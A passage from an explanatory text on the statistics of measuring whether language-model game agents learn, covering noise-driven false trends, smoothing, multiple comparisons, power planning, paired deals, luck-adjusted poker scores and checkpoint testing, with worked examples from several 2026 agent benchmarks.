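An agent that learns nothing often produces a curve that seems to rise or fall, even when every run finishes and the games are independent and equally hard. The invented experiment meets all of these conditions, but each of its ten plotted averages has a standard error of 8.9 points, so chance can easily produce apparent patterns.

### Peaks, streaks and records

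The highest and lowest of the ten plotted scores differ by 27.5 points on average, and by 17 to 40 points in nine experiments out of ten. A typical flat curve therefore ranges from about 36 to 64. The highest score comes after the lowest in half of flat curves, and someone describing a typical curve of this kind could truthfully write that the score climbed from about 36 to 64.

Longer curves have wider ranges, averaging 21 points for five games and 33 for twenty, because a curve with more games is more likely to include an extreme result by chance. Adding runs narrows the range, to 19 points with ten runs.

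If the standard error is known, two measurements chosen in advance differ significantly at the 5 percent level when they are at least 25 points apart. The highest and lowest measurements are that far apart in about 63 percent of flat curves, and testing them as if they had been chosen in advance gives a false alarm in all of those cases.

The first and last points are a fairer choice because their positions are fixed, but they are noisy too. They differ by more than 10 points in 43 percent of flat experiments and by more than 20 in 11 percent. The rise from 45 to 62 in the worked example was not unusual, since 18 percent of flat experiments have a gap at least that large.

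Streaks are also common. In 23 percent of flat curves of ten games, the average rises three times in a row somewhere along the curve, and three falls in a row are just as likely.

A plot of the best score so far is worse, because it can never fall. If the experimenters track each run's best score so far and average it over runs, an agent that learns nothing starts at 50, reaches 67 after three games and 81 after ten. The same effect inflates any measure based on peak scores. Li and colleagues report each agent's highest score in each run, averaged over runs. With GPT-5 Mini, this figure is 48.7 both for an agent that remembers nothing between games and for one that rereads all its earlier games, although their average scores are 30.5 and 37.3.

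### Moving averages

Many plots show a moving average instead of single points. With a window of three games, adjacent values share two of their three games, so one lucky game lifts three values in a row and looks like a broad hump. Smoothing also makes a flat curve cross its true average only about every fourth game, instead of about every second. The economist Eugen Slutsky showed in 1927 that moving averages of random numbers can resemble business cycles.

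Smoothing also makes a fitted line look better than it is. On average, a straight line accounts for 11 percent of the variation in ten unsmoothed points from a flat curve, but about 30 percent in the eight values that remain after three-game smoothing. A regression that treats those values as independent finds a significant trend in more than a quarter of flat curves. The remedy is to fit the line to the original scores and use smoothing only for display, if at all.

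Exponential smoothing, which is common in machine-learning software, can make a single bad game look like a complete learning curve. Each new value combines, for example, 70 percent of the previous smoothed value with 30 percent of the new score. If the first average is 40, which is 10 points too low, and all the others are exactly 50, the smoothed curve runs 40, 43, 45.1, 46.6, 47.6 and so on towards 50. It rises quickly and then levels off, as people expect a learner's scores to do. About one flat experiment in eight starts at 40 or lower.

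The harm from smoothing depends on how wide the window is compared with the whole curve. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (Kolonin, 2026) tests a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by storing sequences of game states and their outcomes. Its learning curves show 30-game averages but cover 5,000 games, so a rise lasting thousands of games can't come from the smoothing. Kolonin also plots the individual scores. In a ten-game curve, even a three-game window covers almost a third of the experiment.

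### Unusual first games

A more ordinary score usually follows an extreme one, because most scores are more ordinary. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the first average in the invented experiment is 35, the expected value of the second is still 50, so the curve will probably jump after game one. If the first average is 65, the curve will probably drop, and the experimenters may conclude that the agent's notes are confusing it.

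In a flat curve, luck in the first game accounts for 90 percent of the variance in the difference between the first point and the average of the other nine. Real learning also often produces a jump after the first game, so a reader can't tell luck from learning by the curve's shape alone.

Choosing agents by their first results makes the effect much stronger. Suppose a team tries ten equally good agents for one game each and studies the one with the lowest score because it seems to have the most to learn. That agent's first score will average about 19, and its next will average 50. If the team counts the trial game as the first point of the curve, the agent gains about 31 points on average without learning anything. Choosing the best of the ten instead produces an equally large decline.

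Regression to the mean also affects what happens after a setback. For each fall in a player's score, Li and colleagues checked whether the next score beat all of that player's earlier ones. In the ten games that stay the same from attempt to attempt, this happened after 13 of 39 falls (33 percent) for the top three human players in each game and after 52 of 238 falls (22 percent) for agents using Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues suggest that humans recover more often from temporary failures, but call the comparison descriptive.

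If every order of the scores is equally likely, the third score is a new best one time in three, the fourth one time in four, and so on, whether or not the previous score fell. Seven of the ten games had five attempts and three had ten, which gives a baseline of 22 percent by chance. Ties, which are common in some of these games, would lower it somewhat. The agents' recovery rate is about the same as this baseline. For the humans, the Wilson interval is 21 to 49 percent, so their higher rate could also be due to chance.

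### Many curves, one of them steep

A test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm on one flat curve in twenty. A study with twenty flat curves, such as one agent playing twenty games, has a 64 percent chance of at least one false trend (1 − 0.95²⁰). The study by Li and colleagues includes 31 agent configurations and twenty games, which makes 620 curves. If none of the agents could learn, about 31 of those curves would still show a significant trend.

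Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction in such cases. For twenty curves, it limits each test to a false alarm rate of 0.25 percent. With five runs per curve, that raises the t multiplier from 2.78 to 6.7, so only very large or very consistent trends remain significant. The correction must cover every curve the team examined, including those it left out of the paper.

Selecting runs has the same effect as selecting curves. In the invented experiment, the steepest of the five runs has an average slope of 2.6 points per game, a fitted rise of 23 points. If a paper shows that run as a typical example, readers will see learning where there is none. Colas and colleagues note that some reinforcement-learning papers report only the average of their best runs.

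Kolonin's experiments show how much the choice of run can matter. Thirty runs of the Breakout program that differed only in random seed had average scores from 3 to 30 over their first 1,000 games. Kolonin used the best seed to tune the program. With that seed, the two best values of one setting gave average scores of 25.8 and 31. This difference is much smaller than the range between seeds, so the comparison can't show which value is better. Kolonin later tested both values on seven seeds, and for the longest runs kept the seeds with the highest and lowest scores and one in between. Kolonin also says that the paper's favourable comparisons with older programs hold only for certain seeds.

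Colas and colleagues describe the best-known demonstration of the problem, from 2017. Peter Henderson and colleagues trained the same reinforcement-learning program ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different programs. None of the papers Henderson's team had reviewed used more than five runs, and neither did their own.

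Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. In the invented experiment, a random split leaves the two averages at a given game more than 10 points apart 43 percent of the time, and the most unequal split leaves them about 30 points apart on average. In reinforcement learning, a run that gets ahead often stays ahead, so the two average curves can stay apart for long stretches.

Colas and colleagues repeatedly split 42 results from a single program in this way. With five runs in each group, Welch's t-test gave a false positive slightly more than 5 percent of the time, and a bootstrap test did so about 10 percent of the time.

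### Why significant slopes are too steep

Chance also distorts results when an agent does learn. Suppose the true slope is 1 point per game, or 9 points from the first game to the tenth. With five runs of ten games, the estimated slope has a standard error of 0.98, so the typical error is about as large as the true slope.

If the experimenters know the standard error, an estimate is significant when it is more than 1.96 × 0.98, or 1.93 points per game, from zero. This happens in only about 17 percent of experiments, which is the power of the test. Every significant positive estimate is at least 1.9 times the true value, and the average one is 2.5 times the true value. The agent gains 9 points, but the experiments that reach significance report an average gain of 22.

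In practice, experimenters must estimate the standard error from the five run slopes, which lowers the power to about 12 percent. A smaller slope can then be significant if the five slopes happen to be close together, but the average significant slope is still more than twice the true slope.

If only significant results are published, the published slopes will be too steep even though every team calculated its own correctly. Because the first estimate was too high, a later team that repeats the experiment will usually find a smaller slope that isn't significant, which can look like a failed replication or a weaker agent. The exaggeration shrinks as power grows. With a true slope of 4 points per game, almost every experiment of this size gives a significant result if the standard error is known, so selection hardly changes the average slope.

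### Agents that cannot learn

A no-memory control shows how large such false trends are in real games. Li and colleagues ran one with three models in Learn2Play Bench, their October 2026 collection of twenty text games. They also tested the same models with five kinds of memory. One puts complete transcripts of earlier games into the prompt. Reflexion writes lessons after each game, and EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a small helper program. The other two, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, come from the web-browsing study described earlier.

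The table gives the average slopes in normalised points per game, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Memory | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 ± 1.05 | −1.08 ± 0.65 | 0.36 ± 0.68 |
| Full transcripts | 4.69 ± 0.96 | 2.87 ± 0.84 | 1.56 ± 0.82 |
| Reflexion | 3.35 ± 1.19 | 2.93 ± 0.64 | 0.97 ± 0.93 |
| ReasoningBank | 2.59 ± 0.93 | 2.85 ± 0.63 | 0.00 ± 1.03 |
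| EvoTest | 1.01 ± 1.05 | 2.52 ± 0.99 | 1.61 ± 0.63 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 0.62 ± 1.23 | 0.43 ± 0.55 | −0.98 ± 0.52 |

Each slope comes from three runs per game, but the standard deviations combine the spread from twenty games, which makes them more reliable than those from a single game. A multiplier of about 2.2 is therefore reasonable here instead of 4.30. (The interval of 14 to 29 points given earlier for Claude Opus 5 used 4.30 and was wider than necessary.)

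Subtracting the control slope shows how much each memory method adds to the slope. For Kimi K3 with full transcripts, the difference is 4.3 points per game, with an interval from 2.5 to 6.0. Transcripts, Reflexion, ReasoningBank and EvoTest each add between 3.6 and 4.0 for Claude Opus 5, and the lower ends of their intervals are all at least 2.2. The intervals for these five of the fifteen differences remain above zero after a Bonferroni correction. The interval for Reflexion with Kimi K3 narrowly fails to do so, with a difference of 2.9 and an uncorrected interval from 1.0 to 4.9.

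The evidence for GPT-5 Mini is much weaker. Its best memory, EvoTest, adds 1.3 points per game (interval 0.1 to 2.4). Agent Workflow Memory seems to make this model worse by 1.3 points per game (interval −2.4 to −0.3). Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for fifteen comparisons.

Differences between the successful memories are also uncertain. The four that help Claude Opus 5 have slopes within 0.41 of each other, which is less than one standard error of the difference between the highest and the lowest. For Kimi K3, full transcripts beat Reflexion by 1.3, but the confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 3.2. In a separate comparison of models using OpenCode, a program that gives them files and a command line, the paper names Qwen 3.8 Max as the strongest learner, but its slope is 0.42 higher than GPT-6 Astra's, with a standard error of 0.94.

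Claude Opus 5 without memory, the control, has a slope of −1.08 with an interval from about −1.9 to −0.3, so it seems to get worse even though it has no memories to lose. Its slope was −0.41 in the ten games that never change, less than one standard error from zero, and −1.84 in the ten whose characters or layouts change from game to game, more than five standard errors below zero. The usual scoring covers only the first five games of most sequences. When the team used all ten games of every sequence, the slope in the changing games was only −0.41. The later versions in the shorter sequences were probably harder for this agent, and all three runs used the same order.

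The hotel game Haunted Inn shows how a shared order can make the usual interval misleading. All three runs of Claude Opus 5 without memory had a slope of exactly 2.5 points per game, and the published averages imply that every run scored 0, 50, 0, 75 and 0. Because the runs are identical, the t interval has no width and excludes zero, so chance differences between the guest lists look like certain improvement. Kimi K3 without memory had a slope of 13.3 in the same game, almost as steep as its 13.8 with memory in OpenCode. The interval for its three runs without memory is −25 to 51.

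False trends appear in unchanging games too. In Dungeon, the rooms, keys and traps are the same every time, so the true slope of a memoryless agent is zero. Yet all three models had positive slopes without memory, of 4.2, 4.6 and 5.6. Their nine runs together average 4.8, with an interval from just above 0 to 9.5, which is barely significant. With ten unchanging games, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a significant slope by chance.

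### PlayCraft: ten redesigned games

In November 2026, Cheng used learning slopes for a different purpose, to evaluate PlayCraft, a system that redesigns video games so that players benefit more from practice. One agent plays a game from screenshots and reports on its experience, and another uses the reports to change the game's code. After three rounds of changes, Cheng compared the final versions of ten browser games with the originals. The games included Snake, Pac-Man and a drone delivery game.

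Each version was tested in new runs, so a lucky run during the redesign couldn't improve the final result. The runs used three settings called Low, Medium and High. Low used a smaller model, and High allowed more reasoning than Medium. Each slope in the results is an average over three runs of ten games.

The paper gives no standard deviations or intervals for these slopes. Suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on its scale, where 100 is the highest of the 90 scores for that version of the game. Three runs of ten games then give a slope with a standard error of 20/√(3 × 82.5), or 1.27 points per game. An agent that learns nothing would have a slope between −2.5 and 2.5 in 95 percent of cases. The difference between two versions has a standard error of 1.80, so for any one game, a gap of less than 3.5 could easily be chance.

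The scale also adds noise. A single game that scores twice as high as any other halves all the slopes for that version.

The next table shows the slope of the PlayCraft version minus the slope of the original:

| Game | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | 1.9 | 5.9 | −0.3 |
| T-Rex Runner | −4.0 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Snake | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Pac-Man | 1.5 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
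| Archery Hunting | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Desert Racing | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Robotic Arm | −0.5 | −4.9 | −4.2 |
| Drone Delivery | −2.6 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Space Shooter | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| Average | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 95 percent t interval | −1.4 to 1.4 | −0.1 to 4.3 | −0.4 to 5.7 |

The intervals treat the ten games as a sample of the games someone might want to redesign. At Medium and High, they only just include zero. They are wide mainly because of differences between games. At High, the ten differences have a standard deviation of 4.3, while noise between runs would produce only about 1.8 under the assumed spread. PlayCraft thus seems to help a lot in some games and to hurt in at least one.

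A narrower question is whether these particular ten games now reward practice more, on average. Only the noise between runs matters here, and averaging over ten games reduces it to 1.80/√10, or 0.57. The averages of 2.1 and 2.6 are more than three and a half times as large, and they would still be more than twice their standard error if single scores varied by 30 points. So the redesign probably did make this set of games reward practice more for the Medium and High players. There is no sign of an average effect for the Low players, and the evidence that PlayCraft would help with ten new games is suggestive but not conclusive.

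Robotic Arm has a large influence on these results. Without it, the Medium interval would run from 1.3 to 4.4. But dropping a game because it spoils the result is another way to create a false trend, and the decline in Robotic Arm may well be real. Cheng notes that the first revision made the arm sway under load and varied the cans' starting positions, which may have made a learned routine harder to repeat.

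Cheng also compared PlayCraft with two other redesign methods, one that only analyses the code and one that tests the game with automatic controllers. With three alternatives and three settings, there are nine paired comparisons of slopes. The intervals exclude zero in two of them, where PlayCraft beats the code-only method at High by 2.4 (0.7 to 4.1) and the controller method at Medium by 2.0 (0.5 to 3.4). Each has a p-value of about 0.01, which is above the 0.0056 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for nine tests.

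Small differences between the average slopes don't need an explanation. PlayCraft's average slope rises by 2.66 from Low to Medium but by only 0.13 from Medium to High. Cheng suggests that the High players have less room to improve because they start with better scores. This is plausible, since they average 47.3 in their first three games against 38.2 for the Medium players. But under the assumed spread, the difference between two average slopes has a standard error of 0.57, so the true change from Medium to High could be anywhere from a drop of 1 point per game to a rise of more than 1.

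## Choosing the number of runs and games, and reducing the noise

Planning before the first game reduces the risk of missing real learning or exaggerating it. The plan starts with the smallest slope worth detecting, which depends on what the experimenters want to know. If they would ignore a rise of less than 9 points from the first game to the tenth, that slope is 1 point per game.

An estimated slope is significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true slope, and 80 percent of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80 percent power, the usual target, the true slope must therefore be at least

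smallest detectable slope = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

The table applies this rule to the invented experiment, with ten games per run. The last two columns account for the fact that the spread is estimated from the runs themselves, as a t interval over run slopes does.

| Runs | Standard error of the slope | Detectable slope, 2.8 rule | Detectable slope, t interval | The same as a fitted rise |
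|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 65 points |
| 5 | 0.98 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 33 points |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 20 points |
| 20 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 13 points |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8 points |

The rule is accurate for 20 runs or more but far too optimistic for three runs. An agent tested in three runs would have to improve from 20 to 85 points to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result.

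Solving the rule for the number of runs gives

runs = (2.8 × standard deviation of the run slopes / smallest slope worth detecting)².

In the invented experiment, run slopes have a standard deviation of 2.2, so detecting a slope of 1 point per game takes 38 runs, or 40 with the t interval. Those 40 runs total 400 games, which would cost $1,200 at $3 per game, the highest price in Li and colleagues' experiments. Detecting a slope half as large takes four times as many runs. Comparing the agent with a no-memory control takes about 77 runs of each, because the difference between two slopes has twice the variance of one. A team that can afford only five runs can still run the experiment, but it will probably miss a slope of 1 point per game, or overstate it if the result is significant.

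### More runs or longer runs

If runs differ in their true slopes, the variance of the average slope has two parts:

variance of the mean slope = (between-run slope variance + within-run noise) / number of runs.

The within-run noise is the per-game variance divided by T(T² − 1)/12, the same sum as in the slope formula. Longer runs reduce only this noise, while more runs also reduce the noise from differences in true slope between runs. The next table shows four ways to divide 100 games into runs. Its last column assumes that true slopes vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points per game.

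| Design | Standard error, equal true slopes | Standard error, varying true slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs of 5 games | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| 10 runs of 10 games | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 5 runs of 20 games | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 2 runs of 50 games | 0.14 | 1.42 |

If all runs learn at the same rate, the longest runs look best. If slopes vary between runs, ten runs of ten games and five runs of twenty games are about equally precise, but the ten runs have a smaller t multiplier. They can therefore detect a slope of about 3.0 points per game, compared with 3.6 for the five longer runs. However many games each run has, the standard error for five runs cannot fall below 2/√5, or 0.89.

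The comparison also assumes that the agent keeps improving at the same rate, since a plateau would flatten the line fitted to a long run. Adding runs takes less time than lengthening them if a team plays the runs in parallel.

### Pilots and earlier results

The formula for the number of runs uses the standard deviation of the run slopes, which experimenters don't know in advance. They can estimate it from a small pilot experiment, but the estimate is noisy. The five slopes from the invented experiment have a standard deviation of 1.55, although the true value is 2.2. A team that trusted this pilot would plan 19 runs to detect a slope of 1 point per game, half the number it needs, and its power would be slightly below 50 percent.

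This error is typical for a pilot of that size. If slopes are normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate from five runs. The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it could be from about a third of the planned number to eight times as many. With twenty pilot runs, it could be from 0.6 to 2.1 times the planned number.

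Colas and colleagues give a similar example for comparing two reinforcement-learning programs. If a five-run pilot underestimates the spread by 40 percent, the calculation gives 7 runs per program when 17 are necessary. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the calculation gives. Few teams working with language-model agents can run such a large pilot. A precaution that needs no extra runs is to repeat the calculation with a standard deviation one and a half times the pilot's and check whether the experiment would still be worth running.

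A small pilot is an even worse guide to the size of the effect. In the invented pilot, the average slope is 1.4 even though the agent learns nothing. The slope in the formula should be the smallest one that matters, regardless of the pilot's result.

Earlier experiments can replace a pilot. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well old results predict the precision of a new evaluation. It covers question-and-answer and programming tests, but their problems are grouped in the same way as games within runs. When a language model attempted 100 maths problems from 100 different templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, because the model tended to get variants of the same template all right or all wrong.

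The standard formula for this loss, which survey researchers call the design effect, multiplies the standard deviation by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of problems per template and ρ is here the correlation between problems from the same template. For an agent's overall average, runs take the place of templates and games the place of problems. In the earlier example of lasting habits, the habits account for a quarter of the variance, so ρ is 0.25. With ten games per run, the factor is √3.25, or 1.8, and it raises the standard error of the fifty-game average from 2.8 to 5.1, as before. (For a slope, the corresponding quantity is the spread of the run slopes.)

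Qiu estimated ρ from pilots of 15 source questions and predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, close to the measured 3.52. Both numbers are medians over 20 repetitions, and individual predictions for the different designs were off by up to 16 percent. With pilots of only six source questions, the errors for the ten-template design ranged from −38 to +20 percent. The predictions had to account for drawing many of the templates from a limited pool. Experimenters can always start another run, so the simple formula suits runs better than it suited the maths problems.

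The pilot used 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 of a full evaluation, so it would be worthwhile only for a team that used the result repeatedly. Using existing results requires no new model calls. For a set of 500 programming tasks, the published results of three earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical other system with errors mostly between −11 and +13 percent. The prediction was less accurate for individual systems, because ρ varied tenfold between them.

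Agents that play games may differ as much. Among the three PrimordialSoup results given earlier, the largest spread of slopes was ten times the smallest. A team could use the spread from an earlier model as a first guess, but it should choose a cautious value and recalculate the spread from its own runs.

Adding runs until the slope becomes significant is different from recalculating the spread, because it raises the chance of a false positive. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulated a poker leaderboard on which someone watches an ordinary confidence interval and stops at the first favourable moment. When there was no real difference, this produced a false positive 61 percent of the time. The paper instead uses confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that stay valid however often someone looks. With three to ten runs, it is simpler to fix the number in advance.

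### The same deals and swapped sides

When an experiment has a control, the simplest way to get more information from each game is to give both agents the same deals. In the earlier card example, with five runs of each agent, the difference between the slopes had a standard error of 0.84 when the agents shared deals. Separate deals would raise it to 1.39, and getting it back to 0.84 would take almost three times as many runs.

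Pairing the runs works best. The first run with memory and the first control run share one sequence of deals, the second pair shares another, and so on. The experimenters then take the difference between the slopes in each pair and compute a t interval from the five differences. If all ten runs used one sequence, the result might hold only for that sequence.

Shared seeds cancel less of the luck when the games diverge. If one agent makes an extra move that uses a random number, every later draw may differ between the two games. The comparison is still fair, but pairing the games then adds little precision.

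*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a form of pairing for two-player poker between language models. The cards for 100 hands were shuffled in advance, and the models played the sequence twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands. The paper notes that pairing reduces the effect of luck but doesn't eliminate it, because the models act differently and the situations diverge. Within a sequence, each model could read the history of all earlier hands, so it had a chance to learn about its opponent. Memory must not carry over from the first playing to the second, or the agent would know the cards.

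In each chess pairing, both models played 20 games with white and 20 with black. In a learning experiment, the order of the colours can create a trend even when the agent plays each colour equally often. Suppose an agent alternates colours over ten games, always starting with white, and scores 20 points more with white. Its games with white (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) come slightly earlier on average than its games with black. This alone makes the fitted line drop by 0.6 points per game, or 5.5 points from the first game to the last. Every run has the same drop, so adding runs doesn't remove it from the average, but starting half of them with black does.

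### Luck-adjusted scores

In some games, experimenters can calculate how lucky a player was and subtract the luck. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known method for poker. It needs an estimate of how good each position is. Each time a card is dealt, it compares the estimate for the new position with the average estimate over all the cards that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference from the final score.

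For example, suppose a position is worth 50 points before a card is dealt, and two equally likely cards would change its value to 65 or 35. An agent that gets the good card and finishes with 70 points receives an adjusted score of 70 − 15 = 55. If it gets the bad card and finishes with 38, its adjusted score is 38 + 15 = 53. The two corrections average zero however the agent plays, so they don't bias its average score. Poor estimates of the positions' values remove less noise but still add no bias. The method applies the same correction to the random choices of any player whose strategy is known and averages over the cards that player could have held.

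In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the adjustment lowered the standard deviation per hand from 26.0 to 8.1 chips, so a tenth as many hands gave the same precision. For language-model agents, Li, Chen and Huang found a median 54-fold reduction in variance across 15 agent configurations and 71,439 hands. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a 30-fold reduction, so 5,000 adjusted hands are as informative as 150,000 unadjusted ones. At 7 to 30 cents per hand, playing fewer hands saves at least $10,000 per evaluation.

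Few games allow this adjustment, because it requires known probabilities and a reasonable way of valuing positions. The valuation must also be fixed before it is applied to a game. Li, Chen and Huang warn that tuning it afterwards can make differences due to chance look significant.

The adjustment removes more noise when the valuation closely matches actual play. In a small poker game where they knew one player's strategy, Burch and colleagues reduced the standard deviation by 99.8 percent when both players used the strategy behind the valuation, but by 75 percent when the opponent called or raised at random. An agent that changes its style as it learns may therefore have noisier adjusted scores at one end of the curve than at the other.

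For learning curves, the adjustment removes only noise within games. With five runs whose true slopes have a standard deviation of 2, a tenfold reduction in per-game variance lowers the standard error of the average slope from 1.33 to 0.95. Almost all of the remaining error comes from differences between the runs' true slopes.

### Finer scores and measures of behaviour

Recording only wins and losses discards information if the game also produces a score. Suppose a win in the invented game means scoring more than 50 points. If the agent's average score then rises by 1 point, its win rate rises by 2 percentage points, but the standard deviation is 50 percentage points for wins and losses, compared with 20 points for scores. Detecting the improvement from wins therefore takes 1.6 times as many games as detecting it from scores. If a win requires 90 points, it takes almost eight times as many,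 because the agent rarely wins and most of its progress happens below the threshold.

The finer score must still reflect how well the agent plays. An agent that learns to protect a lead may win more games but by smaller margins, so its average margin could fall even as its play improves.

Researchers can also examine individual moves, since one game contains many decisions. Guo and colleagues did this in three board games in which the obvious move is often a bad one. In Othello, for example, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later. The researchers used a search program to evaluate the possible moves, then counted how often a player avoided the obvious move when it was clearly worse than the best one. They also measured how often the player chose the best move in positions where the choice mattered most.

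People's play changed clearly between their first three and last three games. In Four in a Row, all 12 participants chose the program's preferred column more often. If improvement and decline were equally likely, all 12 would change in the same direction only once in about 2,000 experiments. In Othello, 10 of 11 made better choices in critical positions, but only 7 of 11 got better at keeping their own options open while restricting the opponent's, a result that could easily be chance (p = 0.55). Four kinds of language-model agent played 128 games each and showed only temporary gains on these measures.

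These measures depend on the researchers' idea of good play, so an agent that finds a different strategy may seem not to learn. A search program with limited depth can also misjudge a move. Positions differ from player to player, and as an agent improves, it may reach harder ones and make more mistakes in them. The moves of one game depend on each other, so the analysis still needs one value per game and one slope per run.

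Better behaviour doesn't guarantee better results either. Singh and colleagues tracked how often agents successfully used the notes and programs they had saved. In Go on a small board, Claude Opus 4.8 went from doing this in about 60 percent of relevant decisions to 93 percent, while its score in test games fell from 40 percent to between 10 and 25 percent. A behavioural measure can help explain a learning curve but shouldn't replace the score.

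### Testing at checkpoints

In the plain design, each point on the curve contains one game per run, because playing changes the memory. Saving checkpoints of the memory avoids this limit. Experimenters can play any number of test games from a checkpoint, even in parallel, and discard anything the agent writes during the tests.

The variance of a checkpoint's average is

(variance between runs + per-game variance / test games per run) / number of runs.

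In the example of lasting habits, the standard deviation is 10 points between runs and 17.3 points between games within a run, due to luck. With five runs, the standard error is 8.9 points with one test game per run and 5.0 with twelve. Unlimited test games would lower it only to 4.5, while ten runs with twelve test games each would lower it to 3.5.

Testing each checkpoint several times also makes it possible to separate two sources of variation, which can't be done with a single game per point. The spread of scores within a checkpoint is measurement noise. Any spread between runs beyond what this noise explains comes from differences in what the agents learned.

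Singh and colleagues used this design for board games. In their harder chess condition, the agent played 16 training games at each of 21 checkpoints and revised its notes and programs after each set except the last. At every checkpoint it also played 12 test games that it never reviewed, one as White and one as Black against the chess program Stockfish at each of six strengths. In Go, it played 20 such test games. The agent also played further test games against stronger opponents, including 32 per checkpoint in the connection game Hex.

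These numbers are large enough to detect big improvements. Claude Fable 5 won 20 percent of its 20 test games in Go at the start and 80 percent at the end, which is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.0004). In chess, its score rose from 37.5 percent at checkpoint 0 to an average of 73.3 percent over the last five checkpoints. The late average comes from 60 games, but the starting score comes from only 12. The gain of 36 points therefore has a standard error of up to 15, which playing 60 games at checkpoint 0 would have lowered to about 8.5. Extra games are most valuable at checkpoint 0 because every later score is compared with that one.

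In Go, as in NetHack, each model had only one run per condition. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially, then made an error in one of its tools at the last checkpoint, and its score dropped sharply. Twenty test games are enough to measure such a drop, but only more runs could show how often agents make such errors.

*S3Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer test games at each checkpoint. Its agents explore a game 30 times and play three test games under stricter rules after every third exploration. If scores have a per-game standard deviation of 20 points, the average of three games has a standard error of 11.5 points, compared with 5.8 for twelve games.

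Two of the paper's three summary measures make this noise look like progress. One is the highest of the eleven checkpoint averages, which would be about 68 for an agent whose true average stays at 50. The other adds up how far the curve rises above its first point and ignores every dip below it, so an agent that learned nothing would on average get the same result as one with a lasting gain of about 6 points.

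The second measure also depends heavily on the first three games. In a chess-based puzzle, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an area of zero when it used summaries of its experience, so its first score must have been its best, 0.52. When it used full histories, the area was 12.28 and the best score was 0.74, which is possible only if the first score was 0.31 or lower. Yet the model had no experience at the first checkpoint in either condition, and the test games used the same seeds. Part of the difference in area comes from the two starting scores, although Shi and colleagues interpret the difference as a disadvantage of summaries.

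The same 33 test games would measure improvement more precisely if they were all played at the first and last checkpoints. Spread over eleven checkpoints, they give a fitted rise with a standard error of 11.0 points. With 16 games at the first checkpoint and 17 at the last, the difference between the two has a standard error of 7.0 points. However, testing only at the ends doesn't show when the agent improved, or whether it got better and then worse. A compromise is to play most of the games at the two ends and a few at one or two checkpoints in between.

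## Deciding between improvement, decline and no answer

Once the runs are finished, the experimenters have an average slope with an interval and must decide whether the agent learned. To do so, they compare the interval with zero and with the smallest slope that would matter. If that slope is again 1 point per game, there are four possible verdicts:

- **Improvement:** the whole 95 percent interval is above zero.
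- **Decline:** the whole 95 percent interval is below zero.
- **Too small to matter:** the whole 90 percent interval lies between −1 and 1.
- **Undecided:** none of these is true.

If the experiment includes a no-memory control, the rule applies to the difference between the two average slopes. The next table shows four cases. The last case uses the five run slopes from the invented experiment.

| Runs | Average slope | Standard deviation of slopes | 95 percent interval | 90 percent interval | Verdict |
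|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 to 6.9 | 2.1 to 6.3 | Improvement |
| 5 | −4.0 | 2.2 | −6.7 to −1.3 | −6.1 to −1.9 | Decline |
| 40 | 0.2 | 2.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 | −0.4 to 0.8 | Too small to matter |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.55 | −0.5 to 3.3 | −0.1 to 2.9 | Undecided |

In the last case the 95 percent interval includes zero, so the agent may not have improved at all. But the 90 percent interval extends to 2.9, almost three times the smallest slope that matters, so a large improvement is also possible.

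With so few runs, the result is usually "undecided". If an agent learns nothing, about 94 percent of experiments with five runs of ten games end this way. Another 5 percent wrongly show improvement or decline, and only about 1 percent correctly show that any change is too small to matter.

A verdict of improvement doesn't mean the improvement is large enough to matter. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, give the example of a school district testing a reading app. The district decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations wouldn't justify the cost. The trial finds a significant gain (p = 0.034), but the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so the true gain may be too small to justify buying the app. The improvement in the table's first row does matter, because the whole interval is above 1. With enough runs, an interval could also extend from 0.2 to 0.8.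 The agent would then have improved, but too little to matter, and the experimenters should report both.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no learning"

An interval that includes zero also includes many other values. Suppose an agent really improves by 2 points per game, or 18 points from the first game to the tenth. With five runs, about two in three experiments will still give a slope that isn't significant.

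Even a p-value close to 1 doesn't show that nothing happened. If five runs have slopes of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, their average is zero and the p-value is 1. The 95 percent interval is −7.9 to 7.9, which allows a rise or fall of up to 71 points.

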